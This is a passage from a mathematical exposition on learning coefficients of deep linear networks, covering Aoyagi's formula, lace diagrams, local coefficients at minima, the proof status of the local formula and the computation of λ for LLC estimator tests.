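The minimum is the codimension of the fibre, and the number of choices that attain it is the number of components of largest dimension. For a target of rank r, the minimum is the value computed from the reduced widths plus r(d_0 + d_N − r).

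The program comes from lace diagrams. If the widths never decrease from one column to the next, we can draw every diagram with horizontal laces. The top d′_0 rows extend across all columns, and on a component each of them has exactly one gap. The rows below start in a later column and have no gaps. For widths 2, 2, 3 and e = (1, 1), the diagram is:

```
column:   0     1     2

          •     •-----•
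          •-----•     •
                      •
```

There are e_i gaps at layer i, so e_i laces end in column i−1. There are e_j + d′_j − d′_{j−1} laces that start in column j and reach the last column. Some of these start after a gap, and the others start because column j has more dots than column j−1. Each product in the program therefore counts pairs of laces that contribute to the codimension.

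For widths 2, 2, 3 the program minimises e_1² + e_1e_2 + e_2² + e_2 subject to e_1 + e_2 = 2. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list the three possibilities. The choices (2,0) and (1,1) give 4 and (0,2) gives 6, so the codimension is 4 and λ = 2. In Aoyagi's formula all three widths are relevant, because 2 + 2 + 3 is at least 2·3. Therefore ℓ = 2, S = 7, M = 4, a = 1 and Q = 17, and

λ = 1/8 + 49/8 − 17/4 = 2.

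Now take three 3×3 layers and a target of rank 1. The four reduced widths are all 2, so the program distributes two drops over three layers. Placing both at one layer gives 4, and placing them at different layers gives 3. The target adds 1·(3 + 3 − 1) = 5, which makes the codimension 8 and λ = 4 (derived). Aoyagi's formula has ℓ = 3, S = 8, M = 3, a = 2 and Q = 16, and the terms are

λ = 5/2 + 1/6 + 16/3 − 4 = 4.

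A rearrangement of the program shows why the two methods must agree (derived). Let x_i = c′_i + e_i. Because the e_i have the fixed sum c′_0, the quantity to minimise equals

(x_1² + … + x_N² − c′_0² − … − c′_N²)/2.

We can picture N columns of blocks with heights c′_1, …, c′_N, and c′_0 further blocks to place on top of them. The sum of the squared heights is smallest if each new block goes on a column that is currently lowest. The columns that start low enough end with nearly equal heights, and the taller columns receive no blocks. The relevant widths are c′_0 and the starting heights of the low columns. The ℓ low columns end with S blocks in total, so a of them have height M and the other ℓ − a have height M − 1. Their squared heights add up to (S² + a(ℓ−a))/ℓ. Substituting this sum into the expression above, halving the result and adding the target's term gives Aoyagi's formula.

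Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi solve the program differently, by finding the point with integer coordinates in a simplex that is closest to a given point. One of their examples has widths 8, 8, 11, 11, 11, 13, 13, 13 and 15 and a zero target. In the block picture, all eight blocks go on the four lowest columns, which start at heights 8, 11, 11 and 11. The blocks raise one of these columns to 13 and the other three to 12. The codimension is 55, so λ = 27.5. The four widest spaces don't affect λ, even if they are made wider.

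### Equal widths

If all widths equal d, the numbers e_k in the program are the rank drops of the component, with sum δ = d − r. The codimension formula for components then gives

λ = d²/2 − (δ² − e_1² − … − e_N²)/4,

evaluated at the most evenly spread drops. If one layer has at least two more drops than another, moving a drop from the first to the second reduces the sum of squares, so at the minimum no two layers differ by more than one drop.

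When N ≥ δ, each layer has at most one drop, so the squares add up to δ and λ = d²/2 − δ(δ−1)/4. For a zero target, this equals d(d+1)/4 for every depth N ≥ d. When N is fixed and the width grows, λ for a zero target approaches (N+1)d²/(4N), as implied by the asymptotic codimension of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi. This is 3d²/8 for two layers and close to d²/4 for many layers.

The table gives the values for width 10, with the multiplicity m from Aoyagi's theorem (derived).

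| Layers N | Weights | λ for r = 0 | m for r = 0 | λ for r = 5 | m for r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 37.5 | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| 3 | 300 | 33.5 | 3 | 46 | 3 |
| 5 | 500 | 30 | 1 | 45 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 27.5 | 1 | 45 | 26 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 27.5 | 101 | 45 | 76 |

Adding layers lowers λ until the network has one layer for each missing rank. After that, each additional layer adds 100 weights and raises the dimension of the fibre by 100, so λ does not change. In the twenty-layer network with a zero target, half the number of weights is 1,000, more than 36 times the true coefficient, so a parameter count would greatly overestimate the model's complexity.

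Higher rank raises λ by limiting how much depth can lower it. A target of rank 5 leaves five rank drops to distribute, so depth can lower λ only from 50 to 45. At rank 9 there is a single drop, and λ is 50 at every depth. It is also 50 at rank 10, where the fibre is smooth.

### The order of the widths

For a zero target, λ depends on the widths but not on their order, since the formula uses only the sorted list. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi were surprised by the corresponding fact about codimensions, because rearranging the widths changes much of the geometry. For example, widths 2, 2, 3 give ten weights, while widths 2, 3, 2 give twelve. Both fibres have two components of codimension 4, but the first also has one of codimension 6.

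Their proof uses equivariant cohomology, a branch of topology that takes the symmetries of a space into account. They assign to each stratum a power series in a variable q that starts with q raised to the stratum's codimension. In the sum of these series, the term of lowest degree shows both the codimension of the fibre, as its exponent, and the number of largest components, as its coefficient. For a zero target they show that the sum equals

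Σ (−1)^s q^(s(s−1)/2) P_s P_{d_0−s} P_{d_1−s} … P_{d_N−s}, for s from 0 to the smallest width,

where P_0 = 1 and P_s = 1/((1−q)(1−q²)…(1−q^s)). The widths enter only through a product, so their order cannot matter. For two width-one layers the sum is 1/(1−q)³ − 1/(1−q), which begins with 2q (derived). The fibre xy = 0 does have two largest components, the axes, and both have codimension 1. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expect that an elementary algebraic proof exists but do not have one. The integer program depends on this result too, because their argument with horizontal laces requires widths in increasing order.

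For a non-zero target, reordering the hidden widths still leaves λ unchanged, but swapping a hidden width with the input or output width can change it, because the term r(d_0 + d_N − r)/2 depends only on the rank and the input and output widths. With a target of rank 1, widths 2, 2, 3 give λ = 5/2 and widths 2, 3, 2 give λ = 2 (derived).

### The multiplicity

The published formulas for the multiplicity disagree by one. Aoyagi gives

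m = a(ℓ−a) + 1.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi translate the multiplicity from her 2024 article into their notation, but their printed expression equals a(ℓ−a), which omits the 1 in her formula.

Aoyagi's version, m = a(ℓ−a) + 1, is correct. The loss (xy)² belongs to a network with three reduced widths of 1, so ℓ = 2, S = 3 and a = 1. Her formula gives m = 2, which agrees with direct integration, whereas a(ℓ−a) gives 1. For a chain of N width-one layers with target 0, her formula gives N, as Lin's product rule does. The shorter expression also fails whenever ℓ divides S, because then a = ℓ and it gives 0, but a multiplicity is at least 1. Aoyagi's formula also agrees with Aoyagi and Watanabe's two-layer theorem. As Aoyagi restates it, the multiplicity is 2 if no reduced width exceeds the sum of the other two and the sum of all three is odd, and 1 otherwise.

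The multiplicity and the number of largest components both depend only on a and ℓ, but they are different quantities. In the block picture, a of the ℓ low columns end up one block higher than the others. There are (ℓ choose a) ways to select these columns, and this is the number of largest components. For a = 1, this number and the multiplicity are both ℓ. Four 2×2 layers with a zero target have ℓ = 4 and a = 2, which gives six largest components and a multiplicity of 5 (derived).

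In deep networks the multiplicity m can be too large to ignore. For width 10, depth 20 and a zero target, it is 101. With 10,000 examples, the λ log n term in the free energy is about 253, and the (m−1) log log n term, which is subtracted, is about 222 (derived).

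## What is the local coefficient at a given point?

Aoyagi's theorem gives λ on the lowest stratum, and λ has the same value at every point on a largest component. Many minima lie only on smaller components, where λ can be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland needed λ at such points to test samplers at minima of different degeneracy within one network. They use a formula for networks whose widths all equal d, which gives λ as half the local codimension of the fibre.

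To apply it to a minimum W, write down the rank pattern of W and find the components that pass through it. By the closure rule, these are the closures of the maximal strata whose ranks are all at least as large as the corresponding ranks at W. Then take the smallest codimension among these components and halve it:

λ(W) = ½ (min c(S) + r(2d − r)).

Here S runs over the maximal rank patterns above the pattern of W that have the same corner entry r, and c(S) is the number of contributing pairs of laces in the diagram of S. A point may lie on thousands of components, but only the largest affects the result. The next section examines how much of this formula mathematicians have proved.

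The formula gives λ but not the multiplicity m. On the lowest stratum, Aoyagi's theorem gives both. Hitchcock and Hoogland say the points there have multiplicity greater than one, but for equal widths Aoyagi's formula gives m = 1 whenever N divides δ, as it does for two 2×2 layers with product zero (derived).

### A minimisation over rank drops

At a typical point of the component with rank drops e_1, …, e_N, the partial product W_j…W_{i+1} has rank d − (e_{i+1} + … + e_j). The component passes through W exactly when none of these ranks is smaller than the rank r_ij at W, which means that

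e_{i+1} + … + e_j ≤ d − r_ij for every partial product.

Before the target's term, the codimension of the component is (δ² + e_1² + … + e_N²)/2. The local formula therefore becomes

λ(W) = ½ (min (δ² + e_1² + … + e_N²)/2 + r(2d − r)),

where the minimum is over all rank drops that sum to δ and satisfy the inequalities (derived).

The inequalities hold because a small change in the weights cannot lower a rank. If W_j…W_{i+1} has rank r_ij at the point, it has at least that rank at every nearby point, so layers i+1 to j can together lose at most d − r_ij dimensions there. When r_ij is high, more of the drops in rank must occur in the other layers. The more unevenly the drops are distributed, the larger the sum of their squares and the higher λ.

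The same result has a shorter form. Since the e_k sum to δ, the difference between δ² and the sum of their squares is twice the sum of the products e_ke_l over all pairs of layers. Substituting this gives

λ(W) = ½ (d² − max Σ e_ke_l), summed over all k < l,

with the maximum over the same rank drops (derived).

On the lowest stratum, every r_ij equals r, so each bound is δ and the inequalities exclude no components. The minimum over all components is then the global coefficient. On a maximal stratum, the bounds for single layers add up to δ, so these bounds alone allow only the rank drops of that stratum's own component. On the strata in between, some of the components are allowed. Moving to a lower stratum loosens the inequalities, so λ stays the same or falls, as semicontinuity requires.

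With two layers, the only partial products besides the whole product are the layers themselves, so the layer ranks determine λ. Let ρ be the larger of the two ranks. If ρ is at least (d + r)/2, the best choice is to place d − ρ drops at the layer of rank ρ and the remaining ρ − r at the other, which gives

λ = ½ (d² − (d − ρ)(ρ − r)).

If ρ is smaller than that, an even split is possible and λ takes its smallest value (derived). For two 2×2 layers with product zero, λ is 2 when ρ = 2 and 3/2 when ρ = 1, matching the values obtained earlier from the Hessian and codimension bounds. At the origin, where ρ = 0, λ is also 3/2, which agrees with the blow-up calculation.

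### Two minima with the same layer ranks

With three layers, the layer ranks no longer suffice. Take three 3×3 layers with product zero, so that d = δ = 3 and r = 0, and write diag for a diagonal matrix with the listed entries. Point A has

W_1 = diag(1,1,0), W_2 = diag(1,1,0), W_3 = diag(0,0,1).

Point B differs only in the middle layer:

W_1 = diag(1,1,0), W_2 = diag(0,1,1), W_3 = diag(0,0,1).

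At both points the layers have ranks 2, 2 and 1. Their strata even have the same codimension, which is 8 (derived). The two rank patterns differ only in the products of two layers. At A, W_2W_1 has rank 2 and W_3W_2 is zero, while at B both products have rank 1. The lace diagrams are:

```
Point A
column:   0     1     2     3

          •-----•-----•     •
          •-----•-----•     •
          •     •     •-----•

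Point B
column:   0     1     2     3

          •-----•     •     •
          •-----•-----•     •
          •     •-----•-----•
```

Three drops have to be placed, and at either point the layer ranks allow at most one at W_1, one at W_2 and two at W_3.

At A, the rank of W_2W_1 adds the condition e_1 + e_2 ≤ 3 − 2 = 1. The third layer must therefore have two drops, which leaves only (1,0,2) and (0,1,2). Both components have codimension 7, so λ = 7/2 (derived).

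At B, the two-layer products give e_1 + e_2 ≤ 2 and e_2 + e_3 ≤ 2. The possible rank drops are (1,0,2) and (1,1,1). The component with drops (1,1,1) has codimension 6, so λ = 3 (derived).

The difference is also visible in the weights. Near A, W_2W_1 still has rank at least 2, so W_3 must send a plane to zero to keep the full product W_3W_2W_1 at zero, which limits its rank to 1. Near B, the image of W_2W_1 can remain a line, so W_3 can have rank 2. For example, changing W_3 to diag(t,0,1) at B, for small nonzero t, keeps the full product at zero and gives all three layers rank 2, which puts the new point on the largest component. The same change at A makes the full product diag(t,0,0), so the loss becomes t².

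We can move from A along the fibre in other directions. Putting t in the last diagonal position of W_1 makes W_1 invertible without changing the product, and gives a typical point of the component with drops (0,1,2). Doing the same to W_2 instead leads to the component with drops (1,0,2). Changing both at once makes the product non-zero.

In the diagrams, each of these changes fills one of the two gaps in the row that has two. Filling gaps can miss components, so the inequalities are the reliable test. For example, with three 2×2 layers W_1 = W_3 = diag(0,1) and W_2 = diag(1,0), one row has gaps at the first and third layers, and the other has a gap at the second. Filling a gap gives the components with drops (0,1,1) and (1,1,0), but the inequalities also allow (1,0,1) (derived). That component can be reached by keeping W_1 and W_3 fixed and putting small non-zero numbers in both off-diagonal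 positions of W_2. This makes W_2 invertible, but the product stays zero because, with these outer layers, it depends only on the lower right entry of W_2, which is still zero.

One more stratum has layer ranks 2, 2 and 1. On it, W_2W_1 has rank 1 and W_3W_2 is zero. Each of its ranks is at most the corresponding rank at A and at B, so it lies in the closures of both their strata. The drops (1,1,1) satisfy its inequalities, so λ = 3 (derived). If a sequence of minima in A's stratum converges to this stratum, λ is 7/2 at every point of the sequence and 3 at the limit. For a sequence in B's stratum, λ is 3 at every point and at the limit.

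### The values on all 77 strata

The ten components of this network have codimension 6, 7 or 9, so by the local formula λ can only be 3, 7/2 or 9/2. The table shows where each value occurs (derived).

| λ | Ranks at the point | Number of strata | Maximal strata among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No layer is invertible, and W_2W_1 and W_3W_2 have rank at most 1 | 46 | 1 |
| 7/2 | All other cases | 28 | 6 |
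| 9/2 | One layer is zero and the other two are invertible | 3 | 3 |

The local coefficient λ is 3 exactly when the inequalities for the drops (1,1,1) hold. For λ to be 9/2, every component through the point must have codimension 9, so one layer must be zero. The other layers must be invertible, because if one were singular, one drop could move to it from the zero layer, giving a component of codimension 7 that also passes through the point.

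Of the 28 strata with λ = 7/2, 24 have an invertible layer. On the other four, all layers are singular, but two neighbouring layers have rank 2 and so does their product. The stratum of A is one of these four. The layer ranks alone therefore determine λ in this network unless they are (2,2,1), (2,2,0), (1,2,2) or (0,2,2).

For larger networks, when N divides δ, the best drops are δ/N at every layer. The local coefficient λ then equals the global coefficient, its smallest value, exactly when every product of s consecutive layers has rank at most d − sδ/N (derived). Minima far from the lowest stratum can therefore still have the smallest coefficient. For example, in a five-layer network of width 10 with target zero, single layers may have rank up to 8, products of two layers up to 6, products of three up to 4 and products of four up to 2.

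### How far λ can vary

The sum of products in the shorter form is never negative, so λ is at most d²/2 at every minimum, whatever the depth and the rank of the target. λ equals d²/2 at minima where all layers but one are invertible. Near such a minimum, those layers can vary freely, and the equation W_N…W_1 = B determines the remaining layer. The network then behaves like a single d × d layer, with one square in the loss for each entry of the matrix.

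If δ is at least 2, no other minima have λ = d²/2. Suppose two layers are singular and some component through the point has all its drops at one layer. Then one drop can move to another singular layer without violating any inequality, which makes the sum of products positive and lowers λ. If δ is 0 or 1, there are no two drops to separate, so λ = d²/2 everywhere on the fibre (derived).

The smallest value follows from the most even distribution. The squares of N numbers with sum δ add up to at least δ²/N, so

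λ ≥ d²/2 − δ²(N − 1)/(4N) ≥ d²(N + 1)/(4N),

since δ is at most d. The ratio of the largest to the smallest coefficient in one network is therefore at most

2N/(N + 1),

and it reaches this limit when the target is zero and N divides d (derived). For two layers the limit is 4/3, for three it is 3/2, and for no depth does it reach 2. The network with A and B attains the limit for three layers, since its coefficients range from 3 to 9/2.

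Both ends of the range can be established without the local formula. Aoyagi's theorem gives the minimum. The upper limit follows because λ is always at most half the local codimension. At a point with only one singular layer, the Hessian has rank d², which shows that λ reaches this limit.

A target of higher rank narrows the range of coefficients. When r = d/2, the smallest coefficient is more than 7/8 of the largest at every depth (derived). For five layers of width 50, λ ranges from 750 to 1,250 when the target is zero and from 1,125 to 1,250 when its rank is 25. At that rank, an estimator with a relative error of 10% could fail to distinguish the most degenerate minima from the least degenerate ones.

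The upper limit also gives a simple check on estimates. Hitchcock and Hoogland compare failed estimates with half the number of parameters, which is a general limit for any model. In a network of N layers of equal width d, this general limit is Nd²/2, or N times the true maximum. In a twenty-layer network, an estimate could therefore be ten times the true maximum and still lie below the general limit.

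### The cost of computing λ

Hitchcock and Hoogland find the components through a point by solving a series of integer programs whose unknowns are the entries of a rank pattern. The first program maximises the sum of all entries, with the corner entry fixed at r and the diagonal entries fixed at d. The lace counts must be non-negative, and each rank must be at least as large as the corresponding rank at the point. Any solution is a maximal pattern, because raising an entry without lowering another would increase the sum. To find another maximal pattern, they add the condition that at least one entry must exceed the corresponding entry of the solution just found. They repeat this until no pattern satisfies all the conditions, then compute the codimension of each pattern found.

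A single program of this kind can take exponential time in the worst case, but Hitchcock and Hoogland report that the method becomes infeasible as N and d grow because there are too many programs to solve. They therefore restrict these tests to networks with two to five layers and widths from 5 to 50, which have at most 12,500 weights. Their tests on the lowest stratum, where Aoyagi's formula gives λ directly, use networks with up to about 100 million weights.

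The worst case for the listing is the lowest stratum, because every component passes through it. With d = 50, N = 5 and r = 1 there are

(53 choose 4) = 292,825

components (derived), and the method would need one program for each of them and a last one to establish that none is missing. Running through the lists of rank drops directly would be much cheaper, since a computer can check 292,825 lists of five numbers quickly. But the number of lists also grows too fast for large networks. For ten layers of width 1,000 and a target of rank 1, it is about 2.9 × 10²¹ (derived).

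Writing the problem in terms of rank drops makes the list unnecessary. The problem becomes a single integer program with N unknowns and a convex objective, the sum of the squares. It has N(N + 1)/2 constraints, or 15 for five layers, which are the condition that the drops sum to δ and the inequalities for the shorter products.

The block picture for the global coefficient also solves this program, with one change (derived). We start with N empty columns, one per layer, and place δ blocks one at a time. Each block goes on the lowest column that can take another block without violating an inequality. If several such columns are equally low, any of them will do.

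This procedure always places all δ blocks. A run of consecutive layers is full if its inequality holds with equality. The union of two full runs is also full if they overlap, by Frobenius's inequality, or if they are adjacent, by Sylvester's inequality. If no column can take another block, every layer belongs to a full run, so these runs merge into one that covers the whole network. That run has room for exactly δ blocks, so all of them have been placed. Constraints of this type define a polymatroid, over which the greedy rule minimises any sum of convex functions, one for each column, including a sum of squares.

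For example, in a network of four 6×6 diagonal layers, W_1 sets the fifth coordinate to zero, W_2 and W_3 each set the sixth to zero, and W_4 sets the second through fifth to zero. Only the first coordinate passes through all the layers, so r = 1 and there are five blocks to place. When the layers are diagonal matrices of zeros and ones, a run of layers can take as many blocks as there are coordinates set to zero by at least one layer in the run.

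The first three blocks go on layers 1, 2 and 4. Layer 3 cannot take a block because W_2 and W_3 remove the same coordinate, which leaves room for only one block between them. Layers 1 and 2 are full, so the last two blocks go on layer 4. The drops are (1,1,0,3), the sum of their pairwise products is 7, and λ = (36 − 7)/2 = 14.5 (derived). The layer ranks alone (5, 5, 5 and 2) would have allowed the drops (1,1,1,2) and the global minimum of 13.5. The difference arises because W_3W_2 has rank 5, the same as W_2 and W_3 separately.

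For the lowest stratum with d = 50, N = 5 and r = 1, the rule places 49 blocks and ends with columns of height 10, 10, 10, 10 and 9. This gives λ = 770, which agrees with Aoyagi's formula (derived). For the ten-layer network of width 1,000, the rule makes 999 placements and checks at most 55 constraints for each. Hitchcock and Hoogland say they cannot tell how samplers compare at less degenerate minima of large networks, because their method for these points does not scale. The greedy rule solves the part of this problem that comes from computing λ.

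There is no general list of components for unequal widths, but computing the local codimension does not require one. A stratum has a larger codimension than any stratum above it in the closure order, so it is enough to minimise the number of contributing lace pairs over all rank patterns above the given one, maximal or not (derived). This minimisation problem has one unknown for each partial product except the whole product, and its objective need not be convex. Koncki and Rimányi reduce a similar problem, for the largest components of the zero-product fibre, to one with N unknowns for arbitrary widths. Their reduction covers only the fibre as a whole and does not include the additional inequalities that the ranks at a given point impose.

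## How far is the local formula proved?

According to the local formula, λ equals half the local codimension at every minimum. In the December 2024 version of their paper, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove this identity only for the global coefficient. They write that they "expect" it to hold at each minimum and leave the question to future work. The copy they posted on a university website contains the same sentence.

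Hitchcock and Hoogland state the formula for equal widths as a theorem but do not prove it. In a following remark, they credit Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi with the local identity, but the result they cite concerns the smallest coefficient on the whole fibre. They also thank Pepin Lehalleur for explaining the results and commenting on an earlier draft, so the theorem may rest on an unpublished argument.

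Two lines of later work could be relevant. Koncki and Rimányi study the components of the zero-product fibre, but not the learning coefficients. Pepin Lehalleur announced a paper on real jet schemes, where a jet is a curve specified up to a finite order. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (2026) uses jets to study real varieties in general. It builds a zeta function from the sets of jets that meet a variety to each given order, and the largest pole of this function is the threshold up to sign. A brief search of preprints found no announced proof of the local identity for deep linear networks, but one may exist.

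Much of the formula nevertheless follows from known results. Since λ is at most half the local codimension, the formula can overestimate λ but cannot underestimate it. Proving the formula therefore requires only a matching lower bound at each minimum.

### Minima on a largest component

At points in the closure of a largest component, half the local codimension equals the global coefficient, which is also a lower bound for λ. The formula therefore holds at these points for any number of layers and any widths.

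This argument proves that λ = 3 at point B, which lies on the component with drops (1,1,1). It also applies to the whole lowest stratum. It doesn't give the multiplicity, which can vary along a largest component while λ stays the same.

At a minimum that lies only on smaller components, the global coefficient gives a lower bound that is too low to be useful. At point A, the bound is λ ≥ 3, but the formula gives λ = 7/2.

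### The rank of the Hessian

Half the Hessian's rank h is another lower bound, and h counts the independent first-order changes of the product. Trager, Kohn and Bruna, in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019), write the first-order change as a sum with one term for each layer. If W_k changes by a small matrix V_k, the product changes by

W_N…W_{k+1} V_k W_{k−1}…W_1.

The columns of this matrix lie in the image of W_N…W_{k+1}, and its rows lie in the row space of W_{k−1}…W_1. Every matrix with these two properties can occur, so layer k contributes a space of dimension r_{0,k−1} r_{kN}. As k increases, the image grows and the row space shrinks. In suitable bases the contributions are therefore overlapping rectangles that form a staircase. The rectangles for layers k and k+1 overlap in a space of dimension r_{0k} r_{kN}, and subtracting the overlaps of neighbouring layers gives

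h = Σ r_{0,k−1} r_{kN} (for k = 1, …, N) − Σ r_{0k} r_{kN} (for k = 1, …, N−1)

(Derived) Only partial products that start at the input or end at the output enter the formula. A product of middle layers can change the local codimension, but it does not affect h.

The formula gives h = 8 − 2 = 6 at point A and h = 8 − 3 = 5 at point B. The Hessian alone therefore gives only the lower bounds λ ≥ 3 at A and λ ≥ 5/2 at B. At both points, some of the directions in which the loss is flat to second order do not lie along the fibre.

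On a maximal stratum, the Hessian is enough to prove the local formula for any widths (derived). In the bases of the lace diagram, each of the product's d_0d_N entries corresponds to one lace that starts at the input and one that reaches the output. A change in layer k changes the entry to first order if the input lace reaches column k−1 and the output lace is present in column k. If at least one of the two laces is complete, some layer always meets this condition, and there are r(d_0 + d_N − r) such entries. If both are incomplete, some layer meets it exactly when the two laces form a contributing pair in the codimension formula.

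The codimension of a stratum also counts contributing pairs whose first lace starts after the input or whose second lace ends before the output. A maximal stratum has no such pairs. If it had one, joining the two laces would raise some ranks without creating a complete lace, so the product would keep its rank and the pattern would not be maximal. The remaining pairs, together with the target's term, are exactly the entries that move to first order. The Hessian rank therefore equals the codimension, and

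λ = codim/2, with m = 1.

For example, the two-layer network with widths 4, 6 and 5 and a target of rank 1 has a maximal stratum with layer ranks 3 and 4. The Hessian formula gives 4·4 + 3·5 − 3·4 = 19, which is the codimension found earlier from the lace diagram.

The fibre is smooth at points of a maximal stratum, but smoothness alone would not prove the formula. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, by Yuki Kurumadani, makes the distinction precise. Let C be the codimension of the set of minima at a non-singular point. Suppose that the other C − h directions across the set affect the log-likelihood ratio only from order k onwards. Under a condition of linear independence, Kurumadani's formula in this notation is

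λ = h/2 + (C − h)/(2k).

The loss x⁴ has C = 1, h = 0 and k = 2, which gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. On a maximal stratum of a deep linear network, h = C, so the second term vanishes. Kurumadani also applies the formula to a case of reduced-rank regression, the statistical name for the two-layer linear network, and the result agrees with earlier ones.

When r equals the smallest width, the Hessian determines λ at every point of the fibre. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* notes that the first-order map then has maximal rank at every minimum, so λ = r(d_0 + d_N − r)/2 (derived).

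### A direct calculation at point A

Neither lower bound so far reaches 7/2 at point A. Gaussian elimination simplifies the loss there enough to read off the coefficient (derived). Recall that

W_1 = diag(1,1,0), W_2 = diag(1,1,0), W_3 = diag(0,0,1).

The upper left 2×2 block of W_1 stays invertible near A, so row and column operations that vary smoothly with W_1 turn W_1 into diag(1,1,x), where x is zero at A. The column operations multiply the product by an invertible matrix on the input side, so they change the loss only by bounded factors. We can absorb the row operations into W_2 and use the entries of the modified matrix as new coordinates for that layer.

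The new W_2 also has an invertible upper left block, and elimination turns it into diag(1,1,y). W_3 absorbs the row operations. The remaining column operations subtract multiples of the first two columns from the third. Moving them past diag(1,1,x) to the input side rescales these multiples by x, and there the operations again have only a bounded effect.

Let p, q and s be the columns of the new W_3. The product is now W_3 diag(1,1,xy), so the loss is comparable to

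|p|² + |q|² + x²y²|s|².

At A, p and q are zero and s is the vector (0,0,1). Near A the length of s stays close to 1, so we can drop the factor |s|². The loss then consists of six squares plus (xy)². The squares contribute 3 to λ, and (xy)² contributes 1/2 with multiplicity 2, as in the width-one network with target 0. Therefore

λ = 7/2 and m = 2,

in agreement with the local formula. The six squares are the part that the Hessian detects. The term (xy)² is of fourth order, so the Hessian misses it.

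This form also shows the two components through A. Up to non-zero factors, x and y are the determinants of W_1 and W_2. Near A, the fibre is the set where p = q = 0 and xy = 0. Its branches x = 0 and y = 0 belong to the components with drops (1,0,2) and (0,1,2), respectively, and m = 1 away from their crossing. At A, λ is the same as at those points, but the volume law has an extra logarithmic factor.

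If W_3 is zero instead of having rank 1, s is also zero at the minimum. The last term x²y²|s|² then has coefficient min(1/2, 1/2, 3/2) = 1/2, and again λ = 7/2 and m = 2. Transposing all the matrices reverses the order of the layers, so the same results hold on the two mirror-image strata.

### Two-layer networks and invertible layers

With two layers, elimination always reduces the problem to a case that Aoyagi and Watanabe solved. Suppose the target is zero and the layers have ranks ρ_1 and ρ_2 at the minimum. We turn W_1 into a block matrix that contains an identity matrix of size ρ_1 and a block X that is zero at the minimum. Let P be the first ρ_1 columns of the modified W_2 and Q the remaining columns. The product is then [P, QX].

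P is zero at the minimum, so each of its ρ_1d_2 entries gives a square. Q has rank ρ_2 there. Eliminating in Q gives ρ_2(d_0 − ρ_1) further squares, one for each entry in ρ_2 rows of X. What remains is a product of two smaller matrices, both zero at the minimum. A target of rank r requires one more change of coordinates, and the general result is

λ = (ρ_1d_2 + ρ_2d_0 − ρ_1ρ_2)/2 + λ_0,

where λ_0 is the coefficient at the origin of a two-layer network with target zero and widths

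d_0 − ρ_1, d_1 − ρ_1 − ρ_2 + r, d_2 − ρ_2

(derived). If one of these widths is zero, so is λ_0. The first term is half the Hessian rank.

All components of the smaller network's fibre pass through the origin, and λ_0 is half the codimension of that fibre. Adding the squares increases both codimensions by the same amount. The local identity therefore holds at every minimum of every two-layer network. Aoyagi and Watanabe's theorem also gives the multiplicity, which equals that of the smaller network at the origin.

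For two 3×3 layers with ranks 2 and 0 and target zero, the Hessian rank is 6 and the smaller network has widths 1, 1 and 3. That network's coefficient is 1/2, so λ = 6/2 + 1/2 = 7/2, as the local formula predicts.

The result extends to deeper networks of equal width when at most two layers are singular. An invertible layer stays invertible near the minimum, so we can change coordinates by replacing a neighbouring layer with the product of the two. The loss then no longer depends on the invertible layer. Repeating this removes the invertible layers and leaves at most two layers (derived).

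Together these arguments prove the local formula on all 77 strata of the network with three 3×3 layers and target zero (derived). Of these, 46 lie in the closure of the largest component. The Hessian argument covers the other nine maximal strata. Another 18 have an invertible layer and reduce to two layers. The last four are A's stratum and the three related to it above.

### Minima that these arguments do not cover

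For equal widths, the minima not covered by a proof have at least three singular layers and lie on non-maximal strata outside the largest components. For unequal widths, networks with three or more layers can also have uncovered minima on such strata.

An example with three 5×5 layers and target zero is

W_1 = diag(1,1,1,1,0), W_2 = diag(1,1,1,0,1), W_3 = diag(0,0,0,1,0).

The layers have ranks 4, 4 and 1, and W_2W_1 has rank 3. The largest component through this point has drops (1,1,3) and codimension 18, so λ is at most 9. The Hessian has rank 16, so λ ≥ 8, and the global coefficient improves this to λ ≥ 17/2. The general bounds therefore give 17/2 ≤ λ ≤ 9.

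Elimination settles this case too, but it does not leave a smaller deep linear network (derived). If v_1, …, v_5 are the columns of the modified W_3, the product has the columns

v_1, v_2, v_3, yv_4 + zv_5, xv_5,

with x, y and z all zero at the minimum. The vector v_4 is not zero there, but v_5 is. We write v_5 as cv_4 + u, where u has four free coordinates, and use y + zc as a coordinate in place of y. The loss is then comparable to 16 squares plus

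(x² + z²)|u|² + x²c².

Leaving out x²c² can only lower the coefficient. The other term has coefficient min(1, 2) = 1, so λ is at least 8 + 1 = 9. The upper bound is also 9, so the formula is correct at this point.

The two-layer argument does not apply directly here. The variable z mixes the columns v_4 and v_5, so the remaining function is not the squared norm of a product of matrices with freely varying entries, and Aoyagi's theorem does not apply to it. A general proof would need a lower bound for all the functions that elimination can produce.

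Semicontinuity reduces the number of cases to check. Suppose the formula is correct on one stratum and gives the same value on a higher stratum whose closure contains the first. By semicontinuity, λ cannot be smaller on the higher stratum. It also cannot be larger, because λ is at most half the local codimension, so the formula is correct there too. For any particular network, it is therefore enough to check the finitely many lowest strata on which each value occurs.

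Hitchcock and Hoogland choose the layer ranks of their generic test points at random, so in networks of three to five layers these points may include minima where the formula is unproved. At such a minimum, the true λ lies between the global coefficient and the formula's value. For five layers of equal width, these two values differ by at most a factor of 5/3.

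## What was the true value in the first tests of the estimator?

When researchers first tested an LLC estimator on deep linear networks, the only exact values they had were Aoyagi's global coefficients. These were correct at some of the tested minima and too low at others.

### From free energy to a sampling procedure

Lau and colleagues start from the local free energy at a minimum w*, which is nL_n(w*) + λ log n to leading order. Solving for λ would give an estimator, but the free energy contains an integral over a ball in weight space that is intractable for a large network, so they approximate the free energy in two steps.

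First, they replace the ball's hard boundary with a Gaussian pull towards w*. The weights w then have a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)||w − w*||²),

where γ is the strength of the pull and β is an inverse temperature. A smaller β gives more probability to weights with a higher loss. Second, they use a result of Watanabe from 2013, by which the average of nL_n under such a distribution agrees with the free energy to leading order if β = 1/log n. Subtracting the loss at w* and rescaling gives the estimator

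λ̂ = nβ (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)).

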